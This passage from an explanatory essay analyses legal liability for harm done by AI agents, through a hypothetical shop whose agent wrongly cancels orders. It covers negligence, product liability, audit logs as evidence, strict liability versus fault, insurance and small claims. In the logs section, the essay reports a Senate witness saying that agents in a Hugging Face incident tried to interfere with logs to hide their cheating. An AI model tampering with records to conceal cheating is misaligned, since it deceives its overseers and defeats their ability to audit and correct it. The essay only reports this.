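| Negligence | The shop, the agent's developer or both | A lack of reasonable care caused foreseeable harm | A real claim for the hospital patient, a doubtful one for the rest |
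| American product liability | The developer | The agent was a defective product and caused an injury | Possible for the patient, if the court counts the software as a product |
| EU directive, if the shop and customers were in Europe | The developer | A defect caused the injury | Possible for the patient only |
| Vicarious liability | The shop | An employee did something wrong at work | Depends on finding such an employee |
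| Hacking law | Nobody | Somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission | Fails, because the agent had permission to use the order system |
| Consumer protection | The shop or the developer | An unfair or deceptive practice | Perhaps an order to change the practice, but not necessarily compensation |

Contract law would resolve most of this case, though debates about AI and responsibility usually leave it out. A company that breaks a promise generally owes damages even if it was careful, so the customers wouldn't need to know whether the shop used an AI agent, a spreadsheet or an employee.

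The customers who lost only money would find it harder than the patient to win a negligence claim, because American courts generally limit such claims for purely financial losses. AB 316 would stop the shop from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. The shop could still argue that nobody would have expected the agent's strange rule about addresses, that the developer had caused the problem, or that the patient should have bought strips at a pharmacy. If a jury put 20 per cent of the fault on the patient, an award of $30,000 would fall to $24,000.

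The shop might then try to recover its costs from the developer. Its chances would depend largely on their contract, which may disclaim the developer's responsibility. The shop could end up paying for a fault that only the developer could have fixed.

### Logs as evidence

The negligence claim depends on what the shop knew and did before the cancellations, so its records could decide the case. Suppose they contain the following:

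| Record | What it helps to prove |
| --- | --- |
| The shop's instruction was to cancel duplicates | The shop didn't intend to cancel genuine orders |
| In a trial three days earlier, the agent cancelled 60 orders, and 3 of them were genuine | The shop could have foreseen the mistake |
| The agent had permission to cancel any number of orders | The shop left out an easy precaution |
| The agent cancelled the patient's order after 212 others | A limit of 20 cancellations a night would have prevented the injury |

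The first record would help the shop against a criminal charge but would hardly help in a negligence case. The other three would hurt the shop. Without the trial, the same cancellations might look like an accident nobody could have expected.

Lawyers advise companies to keep good records. Alston & Bird recommend preserving permissions, instructions, approvals and security alerts, because these can show what a company intended and which risks it knew about. Cohen and colleagues suggest that before reducing any safeguard, a company should record its reasons and who approved the change, since a documented risk analysis can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails has in effect created a federal standard for detailed logs.

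A careless company has an incentive to keep poor records, because missing records make its carelessness harder to prove. The EU's Product Liability Directive reduces this advantage. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

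Logs that look complete may still not settle a dispute. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that companies design most logs for debugging, and such logs don't establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries appeared in, or whether any are missing. AI agents can make this worse. According to Liu, a witness told the Senate subcommittee that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to interfere with logs to hide their cheating. A log is better evidence if the agent can't write to it.

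Du and Chen propose a system in which every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. The system stores the messages in a record that nobody can change without leaving a trace. To find out what caused an accident, it removes a message, runs the events again, and checks whether the accident still happens. If either of two commands alone would have caused the harm, each gets a responsibility score of one half.

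These scores don't have to add up to 1, unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem. The report separates duty, breach, causation and harm, as a negligence case does, so it can also show that somebody broke a rule but the breach made no difference. Du and Chen report that the method cut errors in assigning responsibility by about two-thirds in tests with language models solving maths problems. On an earlier benchmark, the best existing method identified the step that caused a failure only 14.2 per cent of the time.

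The guarantees hold only if the agents influence one another through recorded messages alone, nobody steals a signing key, and the system can repeat the events exactly. Many companies rent models over the internet and can't repeat a run exactly, so they would get only a statistical estimate. The record also can't show what reasonable care would have been. Du and Chen describe the EU's logging duty for high-risk AI as already in force, but the EU has postponed it together with Article 14.

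### Strict liability or fault?

Several proposals would spare victims much of this proof. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said at the hearing. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports a narrower proposal from Ohm, who wants victims of attacks by AI agents to be able to sue under the CFAA, with strict liability for serious injury or death. Liu would extend strict liability to damage to critical infrastructure.

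Economists often compare strict liability with fault by asking which precautions a company would take to save money. Suppose the shop has a 30 per cent chance each year of an incident that costs its customers $20,000. For $3,000 a year, an employee could confirm large batches of cancellations, reducing the chance to 5 per cent. The expected harm would fall from $6,000 to $1,000 a year, so the precaution saves more than it costs.

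Under strict liability, the shop saves $5,000 in expected payments by spending $3,000 on the precaution. Under a fault rule, it saves the full $6,000, because a careful shop pays nothing even when an incident happens. The shop takes the precaution under either rule, but the remaining $1,000 in expected losses falls on the shop under strict liability and on its customers under a fault rule.

This comparison assumes that a court knows the precaution exists and what it achieves. With AI agents, a court often won't know this, because standards of care are unsettled and the shop knows far more about its agent than a judge does. The best argument for strict liability is that it gives the shop a reason to find precautions that no court would think of, and to ask whether it should use the agent at all.

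There are also good arguments against strict liability. Companies that had to pay for harm they couldn't reduce might give up useful systems, because the benefits to customers wouldn't show up in the companies' accounts. Chamber of Progress and TechNet said that even AB 316 would stifle innovation, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it unclear why. Lawmakers would also have to decide who is strictly liable. Holding only the shop liable gives the developer less reason to improve the agent, and holding only the developer liable gives the shop less reason to limit what the agent can do.

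Strict liability also doesn't suit some harms from ordinary use. A hospital patient can show an injury, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't show that she would have repaid. A lender that had to pay for its mistaken refusals would first need a way to identify them. So Ohm's narrower version seems more workable than a general rule that companies pay for every mistake their AI makes.

Insurance could make strict liability easier to bear. The shop would pay a fixed premium instead of risking a large claim, and a victim could collect even if the shop went bankrupt. An insurer might charge less if the shop limited its agent's permissions. But the insurer would need to know how often agents fail, and public data don't show that.

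Shared software is another problem for insurers. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 5 per cent chance of an incident in a year. If the incidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 500 claims a year, and the number will almost always be between 440 and 560. If all the shops use the same model and fail together, the insurer may see no claims for 19 years and then 10,000 in the next. The average is the same, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve and might refuse to cover the risk.

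Congress hasn't settled on an approach. In early December 2026, House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

### Losses too small to sue over

Neither rule gives the shop much reason to be careful if its customers don't claim. Few people would go to court over $40. Let c be the yearly cost of a precaution, p the chance of an incident without it, d the reduction in that chance, H the total harm, and s the share of the harm for which victims claim. A shop that considers only its own costs takes the precaution under strict liability if

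c < dsH,

and under fault, if courts know the right standard of care, if

c < psH.

With the shop's figures, the precaution is worth its $3,000 cost to the shop only if customers claim for more than 60 per cent of the harm under strict liability, or more than 50 per cent under fault. If they claim for only 10 per cent, it saves the shop $500 under strict liability or $600 under fault, so the shop won't take it. Changing the liability rule makes much less difference here than making it easier to claim.

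A class action can help by combining many small claims, although a shop's terms may require customers to bring their complaints separately. A public authority can also act for everyone at once, as the Justice Department did over rent-setting software. It can do so even if 500 people each lost $40 and none of them thinks that is worth a lawsuit.

All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing the harm. The shop's customers know their orders didn't arrive, but the 1,940 people whom the imaginary bank wrongly refused in the city know only that they didn't get a loan. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so each might learn that a new job counted against her. But only a regulator or the bank itself, with access to all the files, could see that the rule was wrong for nearly everyone it affected.
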